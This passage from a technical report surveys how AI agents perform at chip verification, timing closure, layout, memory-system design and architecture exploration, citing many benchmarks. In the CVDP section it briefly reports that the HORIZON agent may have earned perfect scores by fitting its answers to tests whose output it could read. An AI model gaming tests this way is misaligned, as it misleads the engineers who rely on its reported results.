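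Spike would help with Arbel too, because an out-of-order core must finish its instructions in program order and with the same results. But Spike only gives the correct results for a given program, so engineers still have to work out which of those sequences would expose a bug. With several cores, more than one result may be correct, depending on which core reaches shared memory first, so a simple comparison with Spike is no longer enough.

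Frostbite has its own instruction set and no established reference model, so Architect Labs had to produce both the processor and the model that defines what it should do. If an agent misunderstands the intended behaviour, it can put the same mistake into both, and the processor will still pass every test. A new instruction set also lacks the decades of existing software that would expose many faults in a new x86 or Arm processor.

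Qian and colleagues measured how often this kind of problem occurs. The best agent in their study wrote tests that accepted the correct circuit in 90 cases. In 26 of these, the agent's reference model gave wrong predictions for other inputs the researchers tried. Chip companies reduce this risk by having different people write the design and the reference from the same specification. Two copies of one language model are probably less independent than two engineers, because they are likely to misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

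### From 6% to 100% on one benchmark, and 21% on another

NVIDIA built the first broad test of language models on this kind of work, a benchmark called *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems*, or CVDP (Pinckney, Deng and colleagues, 2025). It contains 783 problems, selected from those written by about 35 hardware engineers. Some problems require the model to write a circuit, while others require parts of a testbench, such as the stimulus (the inputs), the checkers that judge the outputs, or assertions (properties that a simulator or proof tool can check).

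In 2025, AI models were much worse at checking circuits than at writing them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model overall, solved 34 to 48% of the tasks that involved writing or changing a design, but only 6% of the checker tasks. Models often wrote testbench code that did not compile.

A year later, *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (Yu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) described HORIZON, an agent running on GPT-5.3 that completed all nine of CVDP's code-generation categories. HORIZON edits the files, runs the benchmark's tests, reads the results and tries again.

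| CVDP task | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one attempt (2025) | HORIZON, after its first step (2026) | HORIZON, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | 25% | 47.8% | 100% |
| Checkers | 6% | 3.8% | 100% |
| Assertions | 19% | 79.1% | 100% |
| Bug fixing | 53% | 25.7% | 100% |

Yu and colleagues caution that HORIZON may have earned its perfect scores by fitting its answers to the tests instead of solving the general problem, because it could read the output of the same tests that decided whether it had succeeded. Engineers also read error messages and try again, but they don't see the final tests in advance. The agent also stopped as soon as it passed. Its stimulus exercised 97.9% of the designs on average, but nobody measured how many bugs the finished tests would catch.

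DVBench, published in November 2026, has 95 tasks based on designs of 142 to 22,722 lines of code. The agent receives a specification and the circuit's inputs and outputs, but not the RTL. It must plan the tests and build a complete testbench under UVM, the industry's standard framework. It can simulate the hidden circuit while it works, but it can't see the grading. Afterwards, the researchers run the testbench on the correct circuit and on ten versions that each contain one planted bug.

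OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working in the coding agent Codex, did best. It met every requirement on 21% of the tasks.

| Requirement | Tasks on which the best agent met it (of 95) |
|---|---|
| The testbench compiles | 95 |
| It accepts the correct circuit | 90 |
| Its reference model makes no errors | 67 |
| It catches all ten planted bugs | 53 |
| Coverage is at least 90% on all four measures | 35 |
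| All of these | 20 |

The problem in the small adder example also occurs in real designs. Of the 35 testbenches with high coverage, 10 missed at least one planted bug. Qian and colleagues also examined 50 failures from an earlier round and found that 35 were mainly caused by inadequate testing, such as inputs that could not distinguish correct behaviour from a plausible mistake. In one case, a queue should have stored its input at the clock edge, but the faulty version kept copying the input for half a cycle afterwards. The agent always held the data steady after the edge, so the correct and faulty queues behaved identically.

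The 21% figure probably understates what agents can do in practice. An agent fails a task if it misses even one bug out of ten, and the agent tested caught 86% of the bugs on average. It also received no coverage reports, which engineers rely on, and averaged only 16 minutes per task. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra did far better than GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's own test on PicoRV32, so the best result on DVBench may soon be out of date. Still, a chip company can't accept a testbench that catches only 86% of bugs.

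Models that review code without running it can make a different kind of error, rejecting code that is correct. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of small modules, one correct and one faulty, showing them one module at a time. Eleven of the models each missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but the 12 models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed no bugs and rejected 13% of correct modules. At those rates, if 5 modules in 100 had a bug, it would flag all 5 and about 13 correct modules. The best reviewer, Claude Haiku 5.5, would wrongly flag about two.

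Mahmud also found that planted bugs are easier to spot than real ones. On the same 42 designs, the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs, which other language models had made, but only 9 of 504 planted ones. Experts reviewed DVBench's planted bugs to make them plausible, but this result suggests they may still be easier to spot than bugs in a real project.

*HWE-Bench* (2026) tests agents on 417 bugs that engineers had fixed in open-source hardware projects. The best agent repaired 70.7% of them, with a success rate above 90% on smaller cores and below 65% on complex systems-on-chip. The difference has more to do with project scope and the kinds of bug than with the amount of code. An agent's record on a core like VerCore is therefore a poor guide to how it would do on a whole chip.

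### More tests than people can run

The strongest reason to expect agents to close this part of the gap is that they can work through far more checks than an engineering team can, as Verkor's agent did with its floating-point adder. Goli and colleagues' system builds a test environment for a small block in about 150 seconds for $0.11. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, its tests covered 74.5% of the lines of code on average, but Goli and colleagues didn't measure how many bugs the tests would catch.

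Agents can also write proofs, which would help more than extra tests because a proof covers every reachable state. *Automated Multi-Line Bug Repair Using Model Checker Aided LLMs* (2026) tests a language model combined with a model checker on RISC-V processors. The language model generates a repair, and the checker tests it against the written properties. This fixed up to 98% of single-line bugs and 93% of multi-line bugs. Tran used freely available tools to find and repair a bug in an arithmetic unit and prove the result correct, but presents this only as a feasibility study.

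The best evidence that agents find bugs people have missed comes from security. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents that examine roots of trust, the components that check a computer's firmware when it starts. The targets included parts of Caliptra, which is used in data-centre chips, and OpenTitan, which ships in Chromebooks. Experienced engineers had already worked on this code, but the agents found 64 previously unknown security-relevant bugs that the projects' maintainers confirmed. At least 37 were in firmware, and only one of the six targets was hardware code, so this is weaker evidence that agents can find faults in circuits.

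The same study shows that agents also miss many bugs. MacDonald and colleagues tried the system on 34 known bugs that engineers had fixed after the models' training data ended. It found 10 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 with the stronger Gemini 4 Argon. With Flash, the agents had spotted 18, but their own reviewers wrongly dismissed 8 of them. Repeating the search helps, since 16 of the 25 distinct issues found across five runs with Flash turned up in only one run. Agents can repeat a search far more easily than people can, but a run that finds no bugs is weak evidence that there are none.

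Extra computing power helps most when a reliable check already exists, such as Spike or a written property. It helps less when the hard part is deciding what the chip should do or which rare combination of events to try. A million more tests of the faulty adder would miss the fault if none of them had a 1 in the same position of both numbers.

Chip companies already use AI for much of their verification work, but mostly in separate tasks. According to Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8% of survey participants use AI, including older machine-learning methods, in verification beyond trials. Only 9.0% have integrated it broadly across the process. The main obstacles participants reported were connecting AI to existing tools, the availability and quality of data, and trust in the results, rather than cost.

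## Timing closure and layout at advanced nodes

A processor can pass every functional test and still fail as a chip because one signal arrives a few picoseconds late. To close timing, engineers must normally satisfy this condition on every path from one register to the next:

clock period ≥ register delay + logic delay + wire delay + setup time + clock uncertainty

After a clock edge, a register takes a moment to output its new value (register delay). The signal then passes through gates and wires, and it must settle at the next register at least a short time (the setup time) before the next edge. Clock uncertainty covers small differences in when the edge reaches each register. Slack is the time left over, and it is negative if the signal is late.

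VerCore's requirements leave very little time on some of its paths. At 1.48 GHz, the clock period is 676 picoseconds. Data from the cache arrives 70% into the cycle, after 473 picoseconds, which leaves 203. If setup time and clock uncertainty take 30 of these, and each gate with its wire takes 15, the signal can pass through at most 11 gates.

In that time, the core may have to handle a branch that depends on a value just arriving from the cache, according to the agent's design proposal, which Krishna and colleagues reprint. The core must pick out the right bytes, forward the value to the decode stage, compare it with another register and choose the next instruction address. Checking whether two 32-bit numbers are equal takes about six two-input gates in a row, which leaves five for the other steps. At the 1.6 GHz Verkor had asked for, the interval would shrink to 188 picoseconds, enough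 for one gate fewer.

A signal can also arrive too early and overwrite a value that the next register is still storing, a problem called a hold violation. A chip with a setup violation may still work at a lower clock rate, but slowing the clock doesn't fix a hold violation, because the same clock edge sends the new signal and triggers the next register to store the old value.

### Wires, corners and power

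Gates generally get faster on a newer process, but wires don't. If a new process halves the width and thickness of wires and the spacing between them, each micrometre of wire has a quarter of the cross-section and so four times the resistance, while its capacitance hardly changes. If the wire also becomes half as long, its total resistance doubles and its capacitance halves, so its delay stays the same. If it still has to cross the same distance, its delay quadruples. Engineers can reduce the delay by splitting a long wire with buffers, but these use area and power.

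Timing estimates made before routing can be badly wrong. In *OpenLayout* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), agents laid out Open910, an open-source out-of-order RISC-V core, with a clock period of 1.5 nanoseconds.

| Stage of the layout | Worst slack |
|---|---|
| Before placement | +0.465 ns |
| After placement | −0.050 ns |
| After building and optimising the clock network | +0.001 ns |
| After routing | −0.431 ns |
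| After final optimisation | +0.008 ns |

Just before routing, the core appeared to meet its timing target exactly, but once the tool had drawn the real wires, the slowest path was late by more than a quarter of a clock cycle. Frostbite's clock speed similarly fell from 800 MHz at synthesis to 500 MHz in layout. *TicTacBench* (2026), a test of coding agents on timing closure, found that the agent that did best before layout did not do best after it.

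Every path must also meet its timing limits on slow and fast chips, at high and low voltage, and at high and low temperature. Engineers call each combination of these conditions a corner, and they analyse it separately for each mode of the chip, such as reading, writing or factory testing. Nainani, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Analysis Agent*, describe eight kinds of report for each combination of corner and mode at NVIDIA, where a report on an industrial design usually lists more than 16,000 paths. Five corners and four modes would produce 160 reports. A repair that speeds up a late signal at the slow corner can make it arrive too early at the fast one.

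Transistors on the same chip also differ from each other, so engineers add a safety margin. In an example from Li and colleagues' benchmark, the timing tool treats data paths as 8.1% slower than calculated, the clock path to the sending register as 4.8% slower, and the clock path to the receiving register as 4.8% faster. If the data path takes 500 picoseconds and each clock path takes 200, the margins add up to about 60 picoseconds, which would be 9% of VerCore's cycle. Timing software removes some of this margin where both registers share the same clock wires.

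Repairs in one part of the layout cause problems in others. A larger gate switches faster but draws more current, which lowers the voltage nearby and slows its neighbours. Wider power wires would help, but they leave less room for signal wires, which must then detour or run closer together. Closely spaced wires disturb each other's signals, an effect called crosstalk. Nainani and colleagues report that crosstalk has become worse beyond 5 nm. Faster switching also produces more heat, which increases the wires' resistance. The layout must still obey the factory's rules on widths and spacing.

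### A one-line change near tapeout

Krishna and colleagues call a last-minute RTL change the most expensive and painful part of chip design. Suppose an engineer discovers shortly before tapeout that a core fails to cancel an unwanted instruction in one rare case. The fix adds one condition to the flush signal, but that signal reaches several pipeline stages, so the extra gate delays many paths.

After changing the RTL, the team has to rerun the functional tests and synthesise the changed logic. Making room for the new gates moves others, and the router redraws their wires, which changes delays and crosstalk in circuits outside the original change. Engineers then repeat the timing analysis at every corner and the checks against the foundry's design rules. If a path is now too slow, they may have to change the RTL again.

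To avoid this, engineers prefer a local repair called an engineering change order (ECO). *PDAGENT-BENCH* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) lists typical examples, such as resizing a gate, inserting a buffer or altering only the metal wiring. *AgenticECO* (2026) tests agents on nine spacing faults in small circuits. It compares three repairs of the same fault by how much of the layout each changes. All three remove every violation, but two reroute the whole design.

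Local repairs such as resizing gates can't fix every timing problem. Hsu's core missed its 640-picosecond target on 27 paths, mostly because the result of one comparison had to reach 66 gates. Hsu had allowed the tools to resize gates but not to change the RTL. A faster version would have needed an RTL change, such as duplicating a register so that each copy drives fewer gates.

It is often hard to tell which kind of repair a late path needs. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *CLOSER-Bench* that the cause may be the RTL, a wrong timing constraint, the position of a large block or a setting in the layout tool. In their trial runs, a circuit with only 751 cells missed its target by 1.46 nanoseconds, while one with 492,693 cells missed by 0.04 nanoseconds. The small circuit took 2.9 minutes to lay out and the large one 22.3 minutes on a 96-core computer, so an agent can run far fewer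 layouts than simulations.

Agents do have an advantage when finished work has to be redone, because they can rewrite a deep pipeline with little effort. Krishna and colleagues changed VerTQ's timing target after the first version was complete, and the agent restructured large parts of the design to meet the new target. The agent also produced two very different versions of an encryption circuit, one for an FPGA and one with a 60-stage pipeline for ASAP7. However, Verkor had already warned in its instructions that the FPGA version would be slow in ASAP7 and told the agent to use deep pipelining.

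### What a clean layout proves

A layout is clean when the tools find no timing or rule violations, but what this proves depends on the process design kit.

| Kit | Can a factory make the chip? | Who can use the kit | What a clean layout shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP7 | No | Anyone | The circuit fits together under plausible 7 nm rules |
| SkyWater 130 nm | Yes | Anyone | The layout obeys the published rules of a real, old process |
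| TSMC 28 nm | Yes | Customers bound to secrecy | The layout obeys the rules of a commercial process |
| Commercial 3 nm and 2 nm | Yes | Customers bound to secrecy | The design is close to manufacture on a leading process, if it passes every sign-off check |

Hsu laid out the same RTL with both open kits. The core reached 124 MHz at 130 nm and 1.50 GHz in ASAP7, 12 times as fast. Hsu describes the ASAP7 figures as research results and expects them to change on a real process.

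The reported clock rate also depends on the corner. Krishna and colleagues give 3.2 GHz for their encryption circuit in ASAP7 at the typical corner. A manufacturer that wants to sell nearly all its chips at one clock rate has to meet that rate at the slow corner, where this circuit's rate would be lower.

The transistors and wires in the 130 nm kit are large, so a clean layout in that kit is weak evidence that an agent could handle a leading process. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the open tools for the kit do not represent commercial sign-off.

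Foundries keep commercial kits confidential, so a company generally can't send the files to an outside language model. Li and colleagues keep the libraries, netlists and raw tool logs on local machines and send the model only summaries, such as the worst slack and the number of violations. This protects the kit, but the model doesn't get details that an engineer would see.

Another solution is to run an open-weight model on the company's own computers. *ORFS-agent* (Ghose, Kahng and colleagues, 2025) found that the open-weight Kimi K2.5 came within 0.24% of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 when both tuned layout settings. That experiment used the two open kits, so it doesn't show how well either model would tune layouts at 2 nm.

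### Agents running layout tools

*OpenLayout* reports the most informative experiment so far, because it used a commercial tool, Cadence Innovus, and TSMC's 28 nm process. The agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and received finished netlists, so they did not have to design any logic.

| Circuit | Cells | Worst slack at the end | Rule violations left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator controller | 176 | +0.622 ns | 0 |
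| 16-bit multiplier | 342 | +0.251 ns | 0 |
| Serial port | 368 | −0.090 ns | 0 |
| TinyRISCV core | 15,012 | +0.021 ns | 0 |
| AES-256 encryption | 15,516 | +0.119 ns | 0 |
| Ethernet controller | 35,172 | +5.530 ns | 0 |
| Systolic array (matrix multiplier) | 41,198 | +0.002 ns | 0 |
| NVDLA accelerator, small | 270,072 | +0.002 ns | 19 |
| Open910 core | 754,981 | +0.008 ns | 125 |
| NVDLA accelerator, large | 1,478,865 | +0.021 ns | 85 |

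Six of the ten layouts ended without violations, and the largest of these had 41,198 cells. The three larger circuits all met their timing targets but still broke design rules. A factory normally accepts a violation only if it has agreed to an exception, so Open910's 125 violations would stop it from being manufactured. Li and colleagues attribute the failures partly to the difficulty of scripting repairs that engineers make by hand in the tool's graphical interface.

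The serial port also failed, although it is a small circuit. Its cells filled 85% of the available area, more than in any other circuit, so crowding may have forced its wires to take longer routes.

Even the six clean layouts were not ready to manufacture, because the system doesn't check whether the layout matches the netlist. The clock targets were also modest, at 200 MHz for TinyRISCV. But the agents used at most 1.62 million tokens per circuit, compared with the tens of billions Verkor used for VerCore, and newer models are available. These results are therefore more useful for identifying what goes wrong than for estimating the limits of what agents can do.

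The agents also relied on procedures written by experienced engineers. On short scripting tasks for one commercial tool, Gemini 3.1 Pro unaided succeeded on the first attempt 18.9% of the time. Access to manuals raised this to 60.0%, and the engineers' procedures to 80.0%. *OpenLayout*'s introduction reports a larger improvement, from 18.9% to 84.4%, but the higher figure allows five attempts. With only the manuals, the agent failed within the first two stages of most of the ten full layouts.

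In *PDAGENT-BENCH*, GPT-5.5 scored 80.4% on basic questions about layout, but its first attempts at scripts scored only 45.5% for Synopsys tools and 42.2% for Cadence tools. Public text contains little about these tools, which probably explains much of the difficulty. About 92% of all the models' scripting failures used the right command with wrong or missing arguments. Such mistakes are easier to correct than a poor understanding of layout, and newer models make fewer of them. GPT-5.1 had scored 31.8% and 27.8% on the same scripting tasks.

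Agents do better when the layout already exists and they only have to improve it. In *Retrieve, Schedule, Reflect*, Ouyang, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on GPT-5-mini eight routed ASAP7 designs and a commercial repair tool, Synopsys PrimeECO. On average, the worst slack improved from −218 to −13 picoseconds, and each design took three and a half hours and cost $1.25. An experienced engineer given the same number of attempts also reached −13. Both ended with five of the eight designs free of timing violations.

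On one of the remaining three, the agent, the engineer and two older machine-learning methods all got stuck at −31.17 picoseconds. That path probably needed a change to the RTL or the placement, which none of them could make. The designs also had no clock network, so the experiment left out a large part of real timing closure.

Tuning a tool's settings brings smaller gains. Ghose and colleagues compared their agent with OpenROAD's automatic tuner on six benchmark problems. The agent's results had up to 1.0% shorter wires and up to a 1.3% shorter clock period than the tuner's, and it needed 40% fewer trials. This saves computing time, but gains this small won't fix a design that misses its target by a wide margin.

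In *AI Agents for Automatic Chip Design from Specification to GDS*, a student project at Arizona State University, Rauniyar asked an agent to both write the RTL and run the layout tools. Three of five small circuits passed, but a 16-bit multiplier ended with 15 setup violations and a filter with 29. Hsu's much larger core closed timing with the same family of open tools, so that agent and its clock targets explain the failures better than a general limit on circuit size does.

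Agents may be most immediately useful for reading timing reports. Nainani and colleagues tested one on reports from industrial designs, with questions such as which stage of a path is slowest. It correctly answered 98% of questions about a single report and 90% of questions that required several reports. The system finds likely causes of timing problems but doesn't repair the layout.

### Autopilot and other commercial products

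Chip companies already use AI products for layout. Synopsys DSO.ai searches for good placement, clock and routing settings, and Cadence Cerebrus applies what it has learned from one design to the next. Both mainly automate the search for settings. An agent could also read a timing report and decide that the RTL has to change.

Synopsys announced a product of this kind, Autopilot, in September 2026. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) reports that Autopilot's seven specialised agents work alongside a customer's own models, data and agents. Synopsys planned to make it generally available by the end of the year.

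The company writes the tools and their manuals and works with the foundries, so it has good access to what academic agents lack. That makes useful automation plausible, but "autonomously" is the vendor's description. The number of agents doesn't show how often they close timing, how large a block they can handle or how many violations an engineer has to fix afterwards. The measured results above come from other systems, so they don't show how well Autopilot performs.

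Outside tests of commercial products may remain scarce. Li and colleagues identify the two commercial layout tools in their results only as "Tool A" and "Tool B" and stress that they are not ranking them. Companies still pay specialists for physical design, as OpenAI did with Broadcom for Jalapeño.

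## Memory systems and whole-chip integration

VerCore's layout includes two cache interfaces, but the caches were not designed. In simulation, a simple model stood in for them and returned data within the same clock cycle. A product needs real caches, address translation to keep programs apart, a controller for external memory, fast interfaces to other devices, and an on-chip network to connect the parts. It also needs circuits for power management, security and factory testing, as well as a package, firmware and drivers.

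### What a cache miss costs

At 1.5 GHz, a 100-nanosecond read from main memory takes 150 cycles. Suppose a core averages 1.5 cycles per instruction with instant memory, the limit that Verkor set for VerCore. If one instruction in four loads data and the core waits for every load that misses the cache, the average becomes:

cycles per instruction = 1.5 + 0.25 × miss rate × 150

| Loads that miss the cache | Cycles per instruction | Speed compared with instant memory |
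|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 100% |
| 1% | 1.9 | 80% |
| 4% | 3.0 | 50% |
| 10% | 5.3 | 29% |
| All (no data cache) | 39 | 4% |

A miss rate of only 4% halves the core's speed. Misses also limit the benefit of a faster clock. At the same miss rate, doubling the clock rate to 3 GHz cuts the average instruction time from 2 nanoseconds to 1.5, which makes the program only a third faster.

Caches keep misses rare by loading more data than each read needs. Reading one byte from main memory typically brings 64 bytes into the cache, as Deep Engineering's *Jim Ledin on Modern Computer Architecture and the AI Infrastructure Layer* explains. A program that reads a long list of 4-byte numbers in order therefore misses on one load in 16, while one that reads from scattered addresses may miss on nearly every load.

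A real cache would also require changes to the core. Krishna and colleagues reprint the agent's review of VerCore's multiplier, which traces instructions cycle by cycle and assumes no cache misses. VerCore freezes its whole pipeline during a multiplication and switches off its request to the data cache. With a real cache, that request could disappear partway through a 150-cycle wait. The core would also have to stay frozen until both the miss and the multiplication had finished. An agent could probably make these changes quickly, but the bugs would appear only when a miss and a multiplication coincided.

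Address translation adds further delay. The operating system gives each program its own virtual addresses, and the memory management unit converts them to physical ones using tables stored in memory. RISC-V's 32-bit scheme has two levels of tables, so translating a new address can require two reads before the load itself. If all three accesses go to main memory, the load takes 450 cycles at 1.5 GHz. Processors avoid most of this delay by keeping recent translations in a small buffer.

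A core can save time by looking up data in the cache before it has finished translating the virtual address into a physical one. But two programs may use different virtual addresses for the same physical memory, so the cache could end up with two copies. If one program then changes its copy, the other reads an old value. NextSilicon's *Arbel* mentions that its engineers had to solve this problem, called aliasing, for their first-level cache.

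### Two cores write to one address

Cores can hold copies of the same data in their separate caches, and a **coherence protocol** keeps these copies consistent. In a simple version, each cached block is in one of three states. "Modified" means this cache has the only valid copy and its core may write to it, "shared" means the core may only read it, and "invalid" means the copy is unusable. A directory records which caches hold each block.

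Suppose cores A and B each have a shared copy of the block containing address 100, where the value is 0. At the same moment, A has to write 1 there and B has to write 2.

| Event | Core A's copy | Core B's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Before the writes | Shared, value 0 | Shared, value 0 |
| Both cores request permission to write | Shared, waiting for permission | Shared, waiting for permission |
| The directory accepts A's request and orders B to discard its copy | Shared, waiting for B's confirmation | Invalid, waiting for permission and data |
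| B confirms, and A writes | Modified, value 1 | Invalid, waiting for permission and data |
| The directory forwards B's request to A, A sends the block, and B writes | Invalid | Modified, value 2 |

B requested only permission to write, because it already had the data. By the time its turn comes, it has lost the data and needs the whole block again, so its cache controller needs an extra state for this situation. Without one, B might write to its old copy as soon as permission arrived. If A had meanwhile changed address 104, in the same 64-byte block, that change would be lost.

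Another race can occur because messages take different routes through the chip, so the forwarded request from B may reach A before B's confirmation does. A can't hand over a block it hasn't yet written, so it must store the request and finish its own write first, which requires another state. A textbook protocol with three stable states has about eight more states for cases like these.

The network can also cause a deadlock. If confirmations get stuck behind requests that can't proceed without them, both cores wait forever. CHI, Arm's standard for coherent on-chip networks, avoids this partly by sending requests and responses over separate channels.

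### Parts that open tools don't supply

An agent can write caches, coherence logic and on-chip networks as RTL, and open-source examples of all three exist. Connections to other chips are harder because they are partly analogue. In DDR5 memory running at 6.4 billion transfers per second, each bit lasts 156 picoseconds. An extra centimetre of circuit-board wire delays a signal by roughly 70 picoseconds, so the interface must measure and adjust each wire's delay when the computer starts. On a fifth-generation PCIe link, a common connection for accelerators and storage, a bit lasts only 31 picoseconds and arrives badly distorted.

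RTL represents only zeros and ones, so it can't describe such a signal. Engineers design these circuits transistor by transistor, using the foundry's confidential models, and test them on silicon from the same process. Most chip companies would rather license an IP block that already works. Even the CPU clusters in NVIDIA's GB10 processor are built around a ready-made Arm unit, the DSU-120, according to Chips and Cheese's *Inside Nvidia GB10’s Memory Subsystem, from the CPU Side*.

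The supplier's confidential documents specify the order of steps for switching the block on, its settings and its signal timing. Verkor's agent worked with OpenROAD, ASAP7, Spike and public RISC-V manuals, none of which supplies a DDR5 or PCIe interface ready for manufacture. An agent without the documents would have to guess, and a wrong setting might cause errors only when the chip was hot. The main obstacle is getting access to the documents, as it is with confidential process design kits.

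FPGAs hide much of this work. Some of AMD's Versal devices include a finished PCIe block as well as memory controllers like those that Redwood Nano probably uses. On one evaluation board, four memory controllers together supply up to about 60 gigabytes per second, according to Xilinx's *Versal Prime -VMK180 Evaluation Kit PCIe TRD Tutorial*.

Power management requires careful sequencing. Switching off an idle unit leaves its output wires at undefined voltages, so the chip must first hold those outputs at safe values. When the unit wakes, the chip has to reset it before reconnecting the outputs. Otherwise, the unit could send random commands to neighbouring units.

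A chip needs test circuits because even a perfect design yields some faulty copies, for example when a speck of dust breaks a wire. Engineers link the flip-flops into a chain so that a test machine can shift patterns in and results out. Hsu's core has 1,607 flip-flops, so 1,000 patterns would take about 1.6 million cycles, or 16 milliseconds at 100 MHz. The chain adds wiring and a little delay to nearly every path, so the team has to include it before closing timing.

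The package has to supply power to the chip and connect it to memory. At an assumed 0.7 volts, Jalapeño's 700 watts require 1,000 amperes. *RPU* (2026) points out that stacks of high-bandwidth memory need dense connections along the edge of the die. Doubling a die's width and height gives four times the area for computing but only twice the edge for memory connections.

When the finished chip starts, its firmware has to switch on and adjust all these parts in the right order. In a secure system, a root of trust checks the firmware first.

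The table compares the five designs. "Unclear" means only that the part is unconfirmed, not that it is missing.

| Part | QTcore-A1 | VerCore | Redwood | Frostbite | Jalapeño |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caches | No | Simulation model only | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Address translation | No | No | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Coherence between cores | Not needed, one core | Not needed, one core | Unclear | Avoided by design | Unclear |
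| External memory controller | No | No | Probably the FPGA's | Unclear | Yes |
| On-chip network | Not needed | Not needed | Yes | Links between tiles | Almost certainly |
| High-speed interfaces | No | No | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, with Broadcom |
| Power management | No | Not requested | Unclear | Idle tiles power down | Almost certainly |
| Security circuits | No | Not requested | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
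| Factory-test circuits | Serial chain, also loads programs | Not requested | Unclear | Unclear | Almost certainly |
| Package | Shared with other projects | None | None of its own | None | Yes, with six memory stacks |
| Software for the chip | Assembler | Existing RISC-V compilers | Firmware, drivers and kernels | Compiler and runtime | Kernels for several models |

Frostbite has the most confirmed parts among the three designs from Verkor and Architect Labs. Architect Labs says its system's output for Redwood included drivers, the programs an operating system uses to control a device. Jalapeño is the only one of the five designs with confirmed high-speed interfaces and its own package, and OpenAI relied on Broadcom for much of that work.

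### Arbel after it booted Linux

NextSilicon's Arbel shows how much work can remain after a core runs an operating system. The engineer who assembled its team had spent 18 years designing processors at Intel and at first thought the plan was almost impossible.

The first Arbel core was already out-of-order and superscalar, but it handled only integers. NextSilicon built it into its accelerator to run the parts of programs that can't run in parallel. The core booted Linux and ran BusyBox, a compact set of basic commands. NextSilicon treated the core as proof that the team was on the right path, not as a finished processor.

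The engineers then widened the core and added vector instructions, coherence and stronger memory structures. They also built a simulator that predicts performance cycle by cycle, and compared its results first with an FPGA and later with silicon. This let them estimate the next version's speed before manufacturing it.

NextSilicon's next step was a test chip with two coherent cores at 2.4 GHz, a CHI network, fifth-generation PCIe and CXL (a standard for attaching memory and accelerators). Although the team was experienced, it used off-the-shelf components for memory, storage, networking and USB to turn the chip into a small computer. The computer ran Ubuntu (a full version of Linux) and programs built with standard compilers.

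The planned 64-core product still needs support for virtual machines, better protection against errors, security features and more ways to find faults. The account is promotional and gives no dates for the individual steps, but it places booting Linux, which Verkor emphasises for VerCore, in Arbel's first generation, before coherence and the fast interfaces.

### Agents as system architects

Designers also have to decide how to divide a chip's area between caches and arithmetic. In *Do AI Agents Understand Computer Architecture?*, Sharan, Chirkov and Abbasloo (2026) tested whether an agent uses knowledge of hardware to make such choices or merely searches well. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, started from a model of NVIDIA's A100 accelerator. It could change 15 parameters, such as the number of multiprocessors and the sizes of three cache levels, within a fixed chip area. The score was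 the simulated time for nine matrix multiplications.

In some runs, the agent received the parameters' names, while in others it received the same parameters as unnamed numbers between 0 and 1, along with unlabeled simulator feedback. Some runs also included a critic, a second agent on the same model that commented on the search so far.

| Parameter names | Critic | Average best time | Simulations per run |
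|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | No | 718.9 µs | 58 |
| Shown | Yes | 744.2 µs | 128 |
| Hidden | No | 819.9 µs | 194 |
| Hidden | Yes | 781.0 µs | 151 |

Without a critic, the names led to designs that were 12% faster, with 70% fewer simulations, which suggests that the agent uses knowledge of hardware. However, the gap was much smaller with the critic, and each row is based on only five or six runs. Many different designs also scored almost equally well, so Sharan and colleagues suspect that the problem was so easy that the results can't separate understanding from good searching.

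In one run, the agent concluded that the caches were larger than necessary and shrank them almost to the minimum to make room for more multiprocessors. One of the tasks then became 9% slower, and the agent dropped the idea on its next turn. Such a mistake is easy to undo in a simulator, but a team that discovered it in silicon would have to redesign the chip.

The best design was 5.4% faster than a model of NVIDIA's H200, but only on the nine tasks the agent had optimised it for. The researchers also held external memory bandwidth constant, so the agent did not have to make one of the hardest trade-offs in accelerator design.

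At a larger scale, *ArchAgent* (Emani and Manjusha, 2026) asked agents to assemble a computing centre limited to one megawatt of power. The agents chose existing chips and networks for a mix of AI and scientific work, and a formula-based model calculated the centre's performance. A system made entirely of NVIDIA's H100 accelerators scored 1.

With the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the agents reached 1.93 in a single run of 100 evaluations. Hill climbing, a simple method that keeps small changes if they help, reached 1.65 in the same number of evaluations. Two shorter runs with gpt-oss-120b averaged 1.71, compared with 1.61 for one shorter run of hill climbing. With Gemma 4 31B, the agents averaged 0.87, worse than the system they were supposed to improve.

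Part of the gain came from choosing newer B200 chips over H100s. The performance model also leaves out congestion in network switches and the time to move a language model's stored data between the machines that process a request and those that generate the answer. These omissions favour designs that divide work among many kinds of chip, so the lead could shrink in a real installation.

In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents extended a simple RISC-V core. A person proposed that the core start several instructions at once and execute them out of order, but the agents did the detailed design and wrote the RTL. Their recorded work included 115 simulations and 40 FPGA implementations, but only four runs on a physical board. As in the other two studies, people set the main options in advance. Frostbite is still the clearest case of agents choosing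 a basic architecture themselves.

### Designs that leave parts out

Architect Labs argues that a new architecture can do without much of the conventional memory system. Frostbite's single-owner values, for example, rule out the race between A and B. If two tiles must update the same counter, the program passes it from one to the other, so the tiles still take turns.

This removes a difficult part of the design, but Frostbite still has a level-3 cache, and a program with more data than fits on the chip still needs external memory. Architect Labs' tests were too small to show how well the design handles such programs.

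Some commercial accelerators also do without automatic caching. Tenstorrent's *Module 2* explains that programs for its chips must explicitly copy data from external memory into the small memories next to the cores. This works well when the program's data needs are known in advance. If a core takes 120 nanoseconds to process one piece of a matrix and the next piece takes 100 to arrive, the core doesn't have to wait for it.

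Explicit copying doesn't help when each address depends on the data just read. Following a chain of 1,000 records scattered across main memory takes at least 100 microseconds, whether a cache or the program fetches them. Databases and operating systems often follow such chains, so caches are far easier to omit from an AI-made accelerator than from an AI-made server processor.

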